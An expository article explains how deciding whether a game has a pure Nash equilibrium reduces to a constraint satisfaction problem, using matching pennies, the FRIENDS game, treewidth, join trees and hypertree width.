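# Deciding whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium by reducing it to a constraint satisfaction problem

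## Games, pure equilibria and constraint problems

A pure Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of one action for every player such that no player gains by changing only her own action. A game may have one, many or none. Researchers study how hard it is to decide from a game's description whether it has a pure equilibrium, and what that difficulty depends on. Much of what they know comes from rewriting the game as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the task is to find values that obey a list of local rules. The rules can be chosen so that the solutions are exactly the game's pure equilibria, so an algorithm that decides whether a solution exists also decides whether an equilibrium does.

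### Players, actions and best responses

A finite game has a finite set of players, and each player has a finite, non-empty set of actions. Each player picks one action without seeing the others' choices. The resulting list of actions, one per player, is called a joint strategy, or a profile in many papers. Each player has a payoff function that assigns a number to every joint strategy, and she prefers larger numbers.

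Let s be a joint strategy, sᵢ the action of player i, and s₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. A best response of player i to s₋ᵢ is an action that gives her the highest payoff while the others stay at s₋ᵢ. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Jiang and Safari, 2010) notes that she always has at least one best response because her set of actions is not empty. She may have several, since actions can tie, and if her payoff never changes, every action is a best response. The joint strategy s is a pure Nash equilibrium when sᵢ is a best response to s₋ᵢ for every player i.

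The difficulty comes from the words "at once". In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin showing heads or tails. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses one to Odd if they differ. There are four joint strategies to check.

| Even plays | Odd plays | Payoffs (Even, Odd) | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1, −1 | Odd, by switching to tails |
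| heads | tails | −1, 1 | Even, by switching to tails |
| tails | tails | 1, −1 | Odd, by switching to heads |
| tails | heads | −1, 1 | Even, by switching to heads |

In every row, one player wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Each switch leads to the next row, and the switch in the last row leads back to the first. If the payoffs were changed slightly so that both players won when the coins matched, heads-heads and tails-tails would both be pure equilibria.

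Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses probabilities for her actions (half and half in matching pennies). Jiang and Safari still find pure equilibria more attractive in many ways, partly because they do not require anyone to randomise. However, some finite games have a pure equilibrium and others do not.

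### Games too large to write down

The obvious way to decide whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium is to test every joint strategy. This works well if the input is a complete table of every player's payoff for every joint strategy, because the work is modest compared with the size of the table. But the table quickly becomes too large as players are added, since n players with m actions each have mⁿ joint strategies. Thirty players with two actions each have 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, joint strategies, and a full table for them holds more than 32 billion payoffs.

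Most large systems do not need such a table, because each player's payoff depends directly on the actions of only a few others. Kearns and colleagues proposed graphical games in 2001 to represent such systems compactly. Each player has her own payoff table, which lists only her actions and those of her neighbours, the players who can affect her payoff. If each of the thirty players has three neighbours, each table has 2⁴ = 16 entries and the whole game needs 480 numbers. In general the size is about n·mᵈ⁺¹, where d is the largest number of neighbours any player has.

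Influence need not be mutual. A small shop may watch the prices of a supermarket that ignores it. A directed graph records this with an arc from each player to every player she influences, so d is the largest in-degree, the largest number of arcs arriving at one player. (*Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, 2026) draws the arcs the other way, so its out-degree is the in-degree of Jiang and Safari.) Ignoring the directions of the arcs gives the dependency graph, which joins each player to her neighbours.

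Players with short payoff tables can still affect each other indirectly. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, give the example of companies in a market. Each company bases its decisions on a limited number of rivals, but those rivals respond to rivals of their own, so the outcome can still depend on every company. With short tables, checking every joint strategy can also take far longer than reading the game's description. A graphical game with 100 players, two actions and three neighbours each takes 1,600 numbers to write down but has about 10³⁰ joint strategies.

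### Constraint satisfaction problems

A constraint satisfaction problem, or CSP, likewise has many local conditions, each easy to check, that must all hold together. In the definition that Lampis and Lu use, a CSP consists of finite sets of variables, values and constraints. Each constraint names some of the variables and lists the combinations of values they may take. A solution assigns a value to every variable so that, for each constraint, the values of its variables form one of the listed combinations.

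Three variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. The first constraint covers x and y and allows (0,1) and (1,0), so the two must differ. The second puts the same condition on y and z. These two constraints have two solutions, (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), written in the order x, y, z. If a third constraint requires x and z to differ as well, both solutions violate it. None of the eight possible assignments then satisfies all three constraints, although any two of them can be satisfied together. If the variables can also take the value 2 and each pair must still differ, there are six solutions, one for each ordering of the three values.

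Matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium for much the same reason. Requiring Even to play a best response puts a condition on the two coins, and two of the four outcomes meet it. The same requirement for Odd is met only by the other two, so no outcome meets both. The translation builds its CSP from conditions of this sort, called Nash constraints, with one for each player that involves her and her neighbours.

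### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers, by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which is at most a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take much longer. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of looking for a clique of 300 Facebook users, a group who are all friends with each other. Anyone given 300 names can check them by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a clique that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

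A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either. If we reduce the problem of deciding whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium to a CSP, it can be solved with CSP algorithms. Proving that this problem is hard requires a reduction to it from another hard problem.

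A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of such problems, including finding cliques and colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Nobody has proved that none does (P ≠ NP), but most hardness results assume it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, another complexity theorist, Aaronson (2026), put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%.

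Solving CSPs is NP-complete in general, since map colouring is a special case in which each country is a variable with three possible values and each border is a constraint. Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is also NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a joint strategy can be checked quickly by trying each player's alternative actions in her own table. Gottlob and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even when every player has three actions and at most three neighbours, so having few neighbours is not enough to make a game easy.

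NP-completeness concerns the worst inputs, but many inputs have some feature that makes them manageable. Parameterised complexity is the study of whether faster-than-polynomial growth in running time can be confined to a number k, the parameter, that measures such a feature. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the input size, f is any computable function of k, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. For example, when n is 1,000 and k is 10, 2ᵏ·n is about a million, while nᵏ is 10³⁰. Both are polynomial in n for each fixed k, but only the first has the FPT form.

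Finding a clique of k vertices, with k as the parameter, is the standard example of a problem that seems not to be FPT. Trying every set of k vertices in a graph of n vertices takes roughly nᵏ steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if the clique problem can be reduced to it in a way that would turn an FPT algorithm for it into one for cliques. Such a reduction must keep the new parameter below some function of the old one.

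One argument for believing that cliques are not FPT no longer holds. It relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The hypothesis implied that no algorithm for cliques could improve much on the exponent k. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This does not imply that an FPT algorithm for cliques exists. W[1]-hardness is still a sign that a problem is difficult, but the evidence for this is now weaker.

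### Treewidth

For games, the parameter that comes up most is treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Its definition goes through tree decompositions. To make a tree decomposition of a graph, one takes a tree and attaches to each of its nodes a set of the graph's vertices, called a bag, subject to three conditions:

1. Every vertex of the graph is in at least one bag.
2. For every edge of the graph, some bag contains both its ends.
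3. The bags that contain any given vertex form a connected piece of the tree.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The definition subtracts one so that trees have treewidth 1.

For a path a–b–c–d, the bags {a,b}, {b,c} and {c,d}, connected in that order, meet all three conditions. The largest bag has two vertices, so the treewidth is 1. Adding an edge between d and a makes a cycle, and these bags then fail because none contains both a and d. The bags {a,b,c} and {a,c,d} work and have width 2. No decomposition has a smaller width, since only graphs without cycles have treewidth 1 or less. Longer cycles also have treewidth 2, because each bag can hold a and two adjacent vertices from the rest of the cycle.

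A k-by-k grid has treewidth k, so grids can have arbitrarily large treewidth even though no vertex has more than four neighbours. For the three-by-three grid, we can number the vertices from 1 to 9, row by row, and take each window of four consecutive numbers, from {1,2,3,4} and {2,3,4,5} up to {6,7,8,9}. Every edge joins vertices whose numbers differ by 1 or 3, so some window contains both ends. These windows form a tree decomposition of width 3, which is the smallest possible.

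Small bags help because removing the vertices of one bag leaves no edge between the parts of the graph that belong to different branches of the tree at that point. If the vertices are the variables of a CSP and each constraint covers the two ends of an edge, an algorithm can start at the outer bags and work inwards. For each bag, it keeps a list of the value combinations that can be extended to everything already processed without violating a constraint. With m values and width w, no list is longer than mʷ⁺¹. For example, a grid three vertices wide and a thousand long has 3,000 variables and, with two values, 2³⁰⁰⁰ assignments, but no list needs more than 16 entries.

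Computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, but Gottlob and colleagues point out that for any fixed k, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a graph has treewidth at most k. A more serious complication for games is that their constraints usually involve more than two variables. If one player depends on a hundred others, who depend only on her, the dependency graph is a star, which is a tree and so has treewidth 1, but her own constraint covers all 101 players. The number of neighbours therefore matters as well as treewidth, and so does hypertree width, a related measure for hypergraphs, whose edges can each contain any number of vertices.

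## Translating a game into a constraint problem

Gottlob and colleagues introduced the translation for pure equilibria in 2003 and published a full account in 2005. The game's description must specify each player's actions, her neighbours, and a way to find her payoff once she and her neighbours have chosen. The translation works for every finite game, even if all players are neighbours of each other, although the resulting CSP can then be very large.

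### The procedure

The CSP has one variable per player, and the variable's values are her actions. It also has one Nash constraint per player, which covers the player herself and all her neighbours. These players are the scope of the constraint. An algorithm builds each player's list of allowed combinations in four steps:

1. List every combination of actions for the player and her neighbours.
2. Find the player's payoff for each combination.
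3. Swap her action for each of her other actions in turn, leaving her neighbours' actions as they are, and find the payoff each time.
4. Delete the combination if any swap pays her strictly more.

In the remaining combinations, the player plays a best response. If she has d neighbours and everyone has a actions, the list starts with aᵈ⁺¹ combinations. At least aᵈ of them remain, because she has at least one best response to each of the aᵈ ways her neighbours can act.

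Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011), in *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games*, point out that Nash constraints are unusual because, whatever values the neighbours take, the player always has a value that satisfies her own constraint. Ordinary constraints need not have this property. For example, "x and y must both be 1" cannot be the Nash constraint of player x, because no value of x satisfies it when y is 0. Each Nash constraint can therefore be satisfied on its own, and a game lacks a pure equilibrium only when the constraints of different players conflict. It also follows that an arbitrary CSP cannot be turned into a game just by reversing the translation, because extra players are needed.

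The lists record which actions are best responses but not their payoffs. If a player's payoffs all double, or all rise by 10, her constraint stays the same. Two games with very different payoffs have the same CSP if their best responses match.

### Why the solutions are the equilibria

Gottlob and colleagues prove that a joint strategy is a pure Nash equilibrium of a game if and only if it is a solution of the game's CSP (Theorem 4.3). The proof uses the fact that a player's payoff depends only on her own action and those of her neighbours. Her constraint covers exactly these players, so it is enough to determine whether she could gain by switching actions.

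Suppose first that the joint strategy s is a pure equilibrium, and let p be any player. If her neighbours play their actions in s, p cannot get a higher payoff by changing her own action. Step 4 therefore did not delete this combination of actions for p and her neighbours, so s satisfies p's constraint. Since p was arbitrary, s satisfies all the constraints and is a solution.

Now suppose that s is a solution, and again take any player p. The actions of p and her neighbours in s form a combination that survived step 4, so no other action would give p a higher payoff while her neighbours play as they do in s. The remaining players' actions do not affect her payoff, so p cannot gain by switching. Since this holds for every player, s is a pure Nash equilibrium.

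By the theorem, the equilibria of the game and the solutions of the CSP are the same joint strategies. An algorithm that decides whether the CSP has a solution, counts its solutions, or lists them therefore does the same for the equilibria.

The proof still works if a player's list of neighbours includes players who do not affect her payoff. Her constraint is then larger than necessary, but it rules out the same joint strategies. Leaving out someone who does affect her payoff is an error, because the actions in her constraint then no longer determine it.

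Other researchers have expressed the same conditions differently. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* uses a probability model, and Jiang and Safari use homomorphisms, which are maps that preserve edges.

### The FRIENDS game

Gottlob and colleagues illustrate the translation with a game they call FRIENDS. Frank, George, Pauline, Robert and Mary each decide whether to spend the evening at a movie or the opera. Frank would like to be with both Pauline and Robert, but if they split up he wants to see a movie with Pauline or an opera with Robert. Pauline wants to be with Frank, preferably at a movie. Robert wants to avoid Frank and prefers opera. Mary wants to be with Robert, preferably at the opera. George does not mind where he goes, but he wants Frank and Pauline to be together, ideally at a movie.

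Each row of the table below lists one combination of actions by a player's neighbours, the player's payoff for each of its own actions, and the actions that remain after step 4.

| Player | Neighbours' actions | Payoff for movie | Payoff for opera | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Pauline movie, Robert movie | 2 | 0 | movie |
| Frank | Pauline movie, Robert opera | 2 | 2 | both |
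| Frank | Pauline opera, Robert movie | 1 | 1 | both |
| Frank | Pauline opera, Robert opera | 0 | 2 | opera |
| George | Pauline movie, Frank movie | 2 | 2 | both |
| George | Pauline movie, Frank opera | 0 | 0 | both |
| George | Pauline opera, Frank movie | 0 | 0 | both |
| George | Pauline opera, Frank opera | 1 | 1 | both |
| Pauline | Frank movie | 2 | 0 | movie |
| Pauline | Frank opera | 0 | 1 | opera |
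| Robert | Frank movie | 0 | 2 | opera |
| Robert | Frank opera | 1 | 0 | movie |
| Mary | Robert movie | 1 | 0 | movie |
| Mary | Robert opera | 0 | 2 | opera |

Here m means movie and o means opera. Frank's constraint covers Frank, Pauline and Robert, in that order, and allows six of the eight combinations. In two of the six, (m,m,m) and (o,o,o), all three go to the same place. In the other four, Pauline and Robert go to different places and Frank can join either one. The procedure deletes (o,m,m) and (m,o,o), in which Frank goes to one place and both his friends go to the other. George's constraint covers George, Pauline and Frank. It allows all eight combinations because George's own action never changes his payoff.

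The other three constraints cover two players each and allow two combinations each:

- Pauline's constraint requires her to do the same as Frank: (m,m) or (o,o).
- Robert's constraint requires him to do the opposite of Frank: (m,o) or (o,m).
- Mary's constraint requires her to do the same as Robert: (m,m) or (o,o).

With so few players, we can solve the CSP by trying both of Frank's actions. If Frank goes to the movie, Pauline must go too, Robert must go to the opera, and Mary must go with him. Frank's constraint allows this because it includes (m,m,o). If Frank goes to the opera, Pauline must join him, while Robert and Mary must go to the movie. Frank's constraint allows this too, because it includes (o,o,m). George can choose either action in both cases, so the CSP has four solutions.

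| Frank | Pauline | Robert | Mary | George | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | movie | opera | opera | movie | 2 |
| movie | movie | opera | opera | opera | 2 |
| opera | opera | movie | movie | movie | 1 |
| opera | opera | movie | movie | opera | 1 |

These four joint strategies are all the pure equilibria of FRIENDS, by Theorem 4.3. Each of the other 28 violates at least one constraint. Filtering the five lists against each other gives the same result without trying Frank's actions one by one. All five friends prefer the first two equilibria to the last two, but the CSP does not rank them because its lists leave out the payoffs.

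### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to mishandle ties. Step 4 deletes a combination only if another action gives the player a strictly higher payoff, so all tied best responses stay. All four equilibria of FRIENDS depend on this, because in each one Pauline and Robert go to different places, which leaves Frank indifferent. If step 4 also deleted ties, Frank's list would shrink to (m,m,m) and (o,o,o), George's would be empty, and the CSP would have no solution.

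Keeping only one best response for each row of the table is also wrong. A program that always kept "movie" when there was a tie would find only one of the four equilibria, the one in which Frank, Pauline and George go to the movie. If it instead broke Frank's two ties by keeping "opera" when Pauline is at the movie and "movie" when she is at the opera, it would find none.

A second mistake is to leave the player out of her own constraint. This is easy to do in a program, because a player does not count as her own neighbour. The constraint then requires only that she have some best response to what her neighbours do. She always has one, so the constraint allows everything. All 32 joint strategies of FRIENDS would satisfy the constraints, and so would all four of matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

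Including the player in her own Nash constraint also prevents her from being assigned an action she doesn't have. In Gottlob and colleagues' definition, all variables share one set of values, which contains every player's actions. If Robert could also stay at home but Mary could not, "home" would still be a possible value for Mary's variable. Her Nash constraint rules it out because it lists only combinations in which she plays one of her own actions. Lampis and Lu instead give each variable its own set of values.

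The third mistake is to confuse the dependency graph with the primal graph. The dependency graph joins each player to her neighbours, while the primal graph joins every two players who appear together in some constraint, even if neither affects the other. In FRIENDS, the dependency graph has five edges: Frank–Pauline, Frank–Robert, Frank–George, Pauline–George and Robert–Mary. The primal graph has one more, Pauline–Robert, because Frank's constraint covers both of them.

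The difference can be much larger. In a star with one central player and a hundred neighbours, the dependency graph has treewidth 1, but the primal graph is a clique with 5,050 edges and treewidth 100, because the central player's constraint covers everyone. A width-1 tree decomposition of the star has at most two players in each bag, so an algorithm that worked through it could not check the central player's constraint.

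Lampis and Lu call the primal graph the co-neighbour graph. If all influence is mutual, this graph joins exactly those players who are at most two steps apart in the dependency graph. If some influence is one-way, some of these edges may be missing. In FRIENDS, Frank and Mary are two steps apart through Robert, but no constraint covers both. Robert's payoff does not depend on Mary, and Mary's does not depend on Frank.

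The dependency hypergraph avoids the confusion because its edges are the scopes themselves. For FRIENDS, the edges are {Frank, Pauline, Robert}, {George, Pauline, Frank}, {Pauline, Frank}, {Robert, Frank} and {Mary, Robert}. The CSP has the same hypergraph as the game, so any method that uses the structure of a CSP's hypergraph applies directly to the game.

### How the description of the game sets the cost

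How long the translation takes, measured against the length of the input, depends on how the input describes the payoffs.

The most explicit description of a game is its full payoff table, which Gottlob and colleagues call standard normal form. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that an algorithm can find every pure equilibrium from this table in logarithmic space, and therefore in polynomial time. Besides the input, the algorithm needs only enough memory for a fixed number of positions in the table. It goes through the table one joint strategy at a time. For each player and each of her other actions, it finds the entry in which only her action differs and compares her payoffs.

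The theorem also covers strong equilibria, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their actions together. A game with n players has fewer than 2ⁿ possible groups, and its table has at least 2ⁿ joint strategies if everyone has two or more actions. Going through all the groups is therefore feasible, because there are fewer groups than entries in the input table.

Graphical form is usually much shorter than a full table. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Solving Graphical Games* (Vickrey and Koller, 2002) gives the example of landowners along both sides of a new road. Each builds a factory, a shopping mall or housing, and cares about what stands on the plots to the north, to the south and across the road. With 20 landowners, a full table for one of them has 3²⁰ entries, about 3.5 billion, but the graphical table has at most 3⁴ = 81. If the wind always blows from east to west, so that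 owners on the east side can ignore what is across the road, their tables shrink to at most 27 entries.

For a game in graphical form, the translation takes little computation, however many neighbours a player has. Her payoff table has one entry for each combination that step 1 lists, so her constraint is never longer than her part of the input. FRIENDS has 28 payoffs in graphical form, and its five constraints allow 20 combinations in total. Gottlob and colleagues observe that logarithmic space is also enough for this step. Solving the resulting CSP can still be hard.

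In what Gottlob and colleagues call general form, a game's description lists the players and their actions and includes polynomial-time programs that compute each player's neighbours and payoffs. Such a description can be far shorter than a payoff table. Suppose a player has 51 neighbours, everyone has two actions, and she gets 1 if she does what most of her neighbours do and 0 otherwise. A few lines of code describe her payoffs, but step 1 would list 2⁵² combinations, about 4.5 quadrillion, and keep half of them. Writing out the constraints therefore takes too long, although checking a single joint strategy remains easy, since the algorithm only has to run the payoff program once for each action of each player.

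Some descriptions do not list the actions. Maria Serna calls this implicit form in her course slides *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2026). An action is any string of m bits, so a player has 2ᵐ actions. In *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) study similar circuit games, in which a Boolean circuit computes each payoff from the bits of everyone's actions. Circuits remain a standard way to describe large games, and *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) also uses them.

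In implicit form, even checking whether a given joint strategy is an equilibrium is hard. Serna proves this with a one-player game built from a logical formula with n variables. An action is a string of n + 1 bits. If the first bit is 0, the player gets 0. Otherwise, the remaining bits assign true or false to the variables, and she gets 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 if it does not. The all-zero action gives her 0, so it is an equilibrium exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. Checking that no such assignment exists is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs.

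### Small neighbourhood and intricacy

When a program computes the payoffs, the translation takes polynomial time only if the constraints are not too long compared with the game's description. Limiting every player to a fixed number of neighbours would guarantee this, but Gottlob and colleagues consider that too restrictive for many settings, so they let the number grow slowly with the size of the game.

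Let ‖G‖ be the length of the description of a game G, d the largest number of neighbours any player has, and a the largest number of actions, with a at least 2. The intricacy of the game is

i(G) = (d × log a) / log ‖G‖.

A class of games has small neighbourhood if a single constant bounds the intricacy of every game in the class. Equivalently, d is at most a fixed constant times log ‖G‖ / log a for every game G in the class. The condition only makes sense for a class, since some constant always bounds the intricacy of a single game.

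The formula comes from counting the combinations of actions that a player's neighbours can take. With d neighbours and a actions each, there are aᵈ combinations. Since aᵈ = 2^(d × log₂ a) and d × log₂ a = i(G) × log₂ ‖G‖, this number is exactly ‖G‖^i(G). If the intricacy i(G) stays below a constant, the lists therefore have polynomial length.

This is also why the bound on neighbours divides by log a. Suppose a game's description is 2²⁰ symbols long (about a million) and we want at most 2²⁰ combinations of neighbours' actions, which means an intricacy of 1. A player can then have 20 neighbours with two actions each, 10 with four actions, or 4 with 32 actions. A limit on the number of neighbours alone would treat these cases differently, although their lists of combinations are equally long.

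It would also invite what Gottlob and colleagues call "cheating", in which a game's designer reduces the number of neighbours by adding actions that encode what several neighbours do. For instance, two neighbours with 1,024 actions each can replace 20 neighbours with two actions each. The player then has a tenth as many neighbours, but d × log₂ a is still 20 and her neighbours still have 2²⁰ combinations of actions.

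By Theorem 4.4, an algorithm can compute a game's CSP in polynomial time if the game comes from a class with small neighbourhood or is in graphical form. The proof for small neighbourhood counts the steps of the procedure. The published count omits the player's own action. Including it multiplies the number of combinations by at most a, and the count stays polynomial because the game's description lists all the actions, so a is at most ‖G‖. Each constraint starts with at most a·‖G‖^i(G) combinations, and the algorithm compares each of them with fewer than a alternatives. Each comparison takes polynomial time, so the whole computation does too, as long as i(G) stays below a constant.

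Games with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours are a special case of games with bounded intricacy. If no player has more than k neighbours, the game's intricacy is at most k, because log a is at most log ‖G‖.

Graphical games need their own clause in the theorem because their intricacy can be high even when their tables are short. The formula for intricacy combines the largest number of neighbours any player has with the largest number of actions any player has, and these may belong to unrelated players. Suppose one player has 20 neighbours with two actions each, and another has no neighbours but a million actions. The intricacy is above 15, which would allow astronomically long lists, but the payoff tables have only about three million entries in total.

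### The same idea for mixed equilibria

Gottlob and colleagues acknowledge that Vickrey and Koller had already used constraint problems in 2002 to find approximate mixed equilibria of graphical games. Vickrey and Koller's CSP also has one variable and one constraint per player, but the values are mixed strategies. Each player's constraint requires her regret, the most she could gain on average by switching strategies, to be at most a chosen number ε. If the only values are pure strategies and ε is 0, this becomes the Nash constraint.

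There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so Vickrey and Koller restrict each player to a finite grid of probabilities. This makes the method less exact than the translation for pure equilibria. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but the CSP may have no solution if the grid is too coarse. A sufficiently fine grid guarantees a solution but makes the constraints much larger. For a version of the road game with two actions, they calculate that guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.2 takes about 1,250 grid points per player. A constraint on one landowner and three neighbours would then involve checking about 2.4 trillion combinations, compared with 16 for pure strategies.

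Vickrey and Koller therefore also propose a version without a fixed ε. It stores each player's regret instead of a yes or no, and looks for the joint strategy on the grid that minimizes the largest regret of any player. This always gives an answer, but the remaining regret may be large if the grid is coarse.

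## Solving the constraint problem when interactions are nearly acyclic

How hard a game's CSP is to solve depends partly on how the scopes of its constraints overlap. If the scopes fit together in a tree, an algorithm can solve the CSP by comparing the lists of allowed strategy combinations for constraints that are adjacent in the tree, without examining a complete joint strategy. The same method works for games whose scopes nearly form a tree, but it requires more computation the further they are from one.

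### Join trees

A join tree of a hypergraph is a tree whose nodes are the hyperedges, arranged so that the hyperedges containing any given vertex form a connected piece of the tree. A hypergraph is acyclic if it has a join tree.

The nodes of a game's join tree are the scopes of its Nash constraints. FRIENDS has a join tree with Frank's scope at the root. The scopes of Pauline, Robert and George are children of Frank's, and Mary's is a child of Robert's. Robert belongs to the scopes of Frank, Robert and Mary, which form a path in the tree.

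The dependency graph of FRIENDS is not acyclic, because Frank, Pauline and George form a triangle. An acyclic dependency graph always gives an acyclic hypergraph, so acyclicity of the hypergraph is the weaker condition. Adding influences between players can make a cyclic hypergraph acyclic. If Ann watches only Bob, Bob watches only Cleo and Cleo watches only Ann, the scopes are {Ann, Bob}, {Bob, Cleo} and {Cleo, Ann}. Whichever scope goes in the middle, the other two share a player who is missing from it, so there is no join tree. If each of the three watches both others, all the scopes are the same set, so any tree connecting them is a join tree.

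Graham's algorithm finds a join tree, or shows that there is none, by repeating two steps for as long as it can:

1. Delete a player who belongs to only one scope.
2. Delete a scope that lies inside another scope, and connect the two in the tree.

The hypergraph is acyclic exactly when a single scope remains at the end. In FRIENDS, Mary belongs only to her own scope. Deleting her from it leaves {Robert}, which lies inside Robert's scope, so Mary's node becomes a child of Robert's. Deleting George from his scope leaves {Pauline, Frank}, which lies inside Frank's. Pauline's and Robert's scopes already lie inside Frank's, so only Frank's remains. When Ann, Bob and Cleo are in a ring, the algorithm cannot take a step, so their hypergraph is not acyclic.

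### Filtering in two passes

Yannakakis published the standard method for acyclic problems in 1981 as a way to answer database queries. Gottlob and colleagues apply it to the Nash constraints. Each node of the join tree starts with its player's list of allowed combinations.

1. Work upwards from the leaves. When all the children of a node are finished, compare the node's list with each child's list. Delete every combination for which the child has no combination that agrees on the players they share.
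2. Look at the root. If its list is empty, the game has no pure equilibrium, and the algorithm stops.
3. Work downwards from the root, filtering each child's list against its parent's in the same way.

Database researchers call this filtering a semijoin. In FRIENDS, the upward pass first compares Robert's list with Mary's. Mary has a best response wherever Robert goes, so Robert's list does not change. The root then changes as follows, with each combination written in the order Frank, Pauline, Robert.

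| Frank's list after | Combinations left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| the translation | mmm, mmo, omo, mom, oom, ooo | 6 |
| comparison with Pauline's | mmm, mmo, oom, ooo | 4 |
| comparison with Robert's | mmo, oom | 2 |
| comparison with George's | mmo, oom | 2 |

Pauline's list keeps only the combinations in which she and Frank go to the same place, and Robert's keeps those in which he and Frank go to different places. The root is not empty, so FRIENDS has a pure equilibrium. On the way down, only George's list shrinks, losing the four combinations in which Frank and Pauline are apart.

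The method works because, after the upward pass, every combination left at a node extends to a choice of actions that satisfies all the constraints below it. This is true at a leaf because there is nothing below it. Higher up, each remaining combination agrees with at least one remaining combination in each child, which extends through that child's branch. These extensions cannot conflict, since any player who appears in two branches also appears in the node itself, where her action is already fixed. A combination that remains at the root therefore extends to an equilibrium. After the downward pass, the same is true of every combination in every list.

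### Reading off the equilibria

To find one equilibrium, the algorithm picks any combination at the root and then, going down, any matching combination at each child. With mmo at the root of FRIENDS, Pauline's action is fixed, Robert's constraint holds, Mary must go to the opera, and George can choose either action. The algorithm never has to backtrack. A search without the filtering could start from mmm, which satisfies both Frank's and Pauline's constraints, and fail only on reaching Robert's constraint. Picking combinations with the highest payoffs gives a Pareto equilibrium.

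To find all equilibria, the algorithm follows every matching combination instead of one. Each branch of this search ends in an equilibrium, so the total time is polynomial in the combined size of the game and the list of equilibria. That list can be exponentially long. If 30 more friends with George's preferences join FRIENDS, each adds a table of eight payoffs, but the number of equilibria rises from 4 to 2 × 2³¹, about 4.3 billion. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium, or finding one, is still quick.

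Gottlob and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.5 that both of these tasks take polynomial time for games with acyclic hypergraphs, provided that the games are in graphical form or come from a class with small neighbourhood. This last condition keeps the lists short enough to write out. Without it, payoffs may come from programs, and the problem is NP-complete even for acyclic games.

### Hypertree width

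Few real networks of influence are exactly acyclic. Hypertree width measures how many constraints an algorithm has to merge at a time to make the structure acyclic. A hypertree decomposition is a rooted tree in which each node has a bag, which is a set of players, and a set of guards, which are scopes. It must meet four conditions:

1. Every scope lies inside some bag.
2. The bags that contain any given player form a connected piece of the tree.
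3. Each bag contains only players who belong to at least one of the node's guards.
4. If a player belongs to one of a node's guards and to a bag at or below that node, she also belongs to the node's own bag.

The width of the decomposition is the largest number of guards at any node, and the hypertree width of the hypergraph is the smallest width of any decomposition. A join tree is a decomposition of width 1, in which each node's only guard is its own scope, and the hypergraphs of width 1 are exactly the acyclic ones. Computing hypertree width is NP-hard, but for any fixed k an algorithm can find a decomposition of width at most k in polynomial time if one exists. The fourth condition helps to make this possible. Dropping it gives generalised hypertree width, which is never much smaller. Grohe and Marx, in *Constraint Solving via Fractional Edge Covers*, cite a proof that a hypergraph of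 generalised hypertree width w has hypertree width at most 3w + 1.

Treewidth measures a bag in a tree decomposition of a graph by the number of players in it, while hypertree width measures a bag by the number of constraint scopes needed to cover its players. A bag of a hundred players therefore counts as only 1 towards hypertree width if a single constraint covers them all.

Gottlob and colleagues illustrate width 2 by adding a sixth player to FRIENDS. Laura would like to go to the movie with George, or to the opera with Pauline and Mary, so her scope is {Laura, George, Pauline, Mary}. Nobody else cares what she does, but her scope still creates a cycle. It links Mary to George, George's scope links him to Frank, Frank's links him to Robert, and Mary's links Robert back to Mary. Graham's algorithm gets stuck, so the width is at least 2.

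A decomposition of width 2 puts all six players in the root's bag, with Laura's and Frank's scopes as guards, and gives each of the other four scopes a leaf. The algorithm merges Laura's and Frank's lists into a single list of the six-player combinations that satisfy both. If Laura is never indifferent, her list has eight combinations, one for each way George, Pauline and Mary can act. Four of them have Pauline at the movie and four at the opera. Frank's list has three combinations for each of Pauline's choices, so the merged list has 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 24. The upward pass then cuts it to 16 with Pauline's constraint, to 8 with Robert's and to 4 with Mary's. These are the four equilibria of FRIENDS, each with Laura's best response added.

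A larger game doesn't need a bag that contains every player, but the procedure is the same. At each node, the algorithm merges the guards' lists and keeps only the actions of players in the bag. It adds a leaf for any constraint not fully checked at any node. This produces an acyclic CSP with the same solutions as the original, and the two-pass method can solve it.

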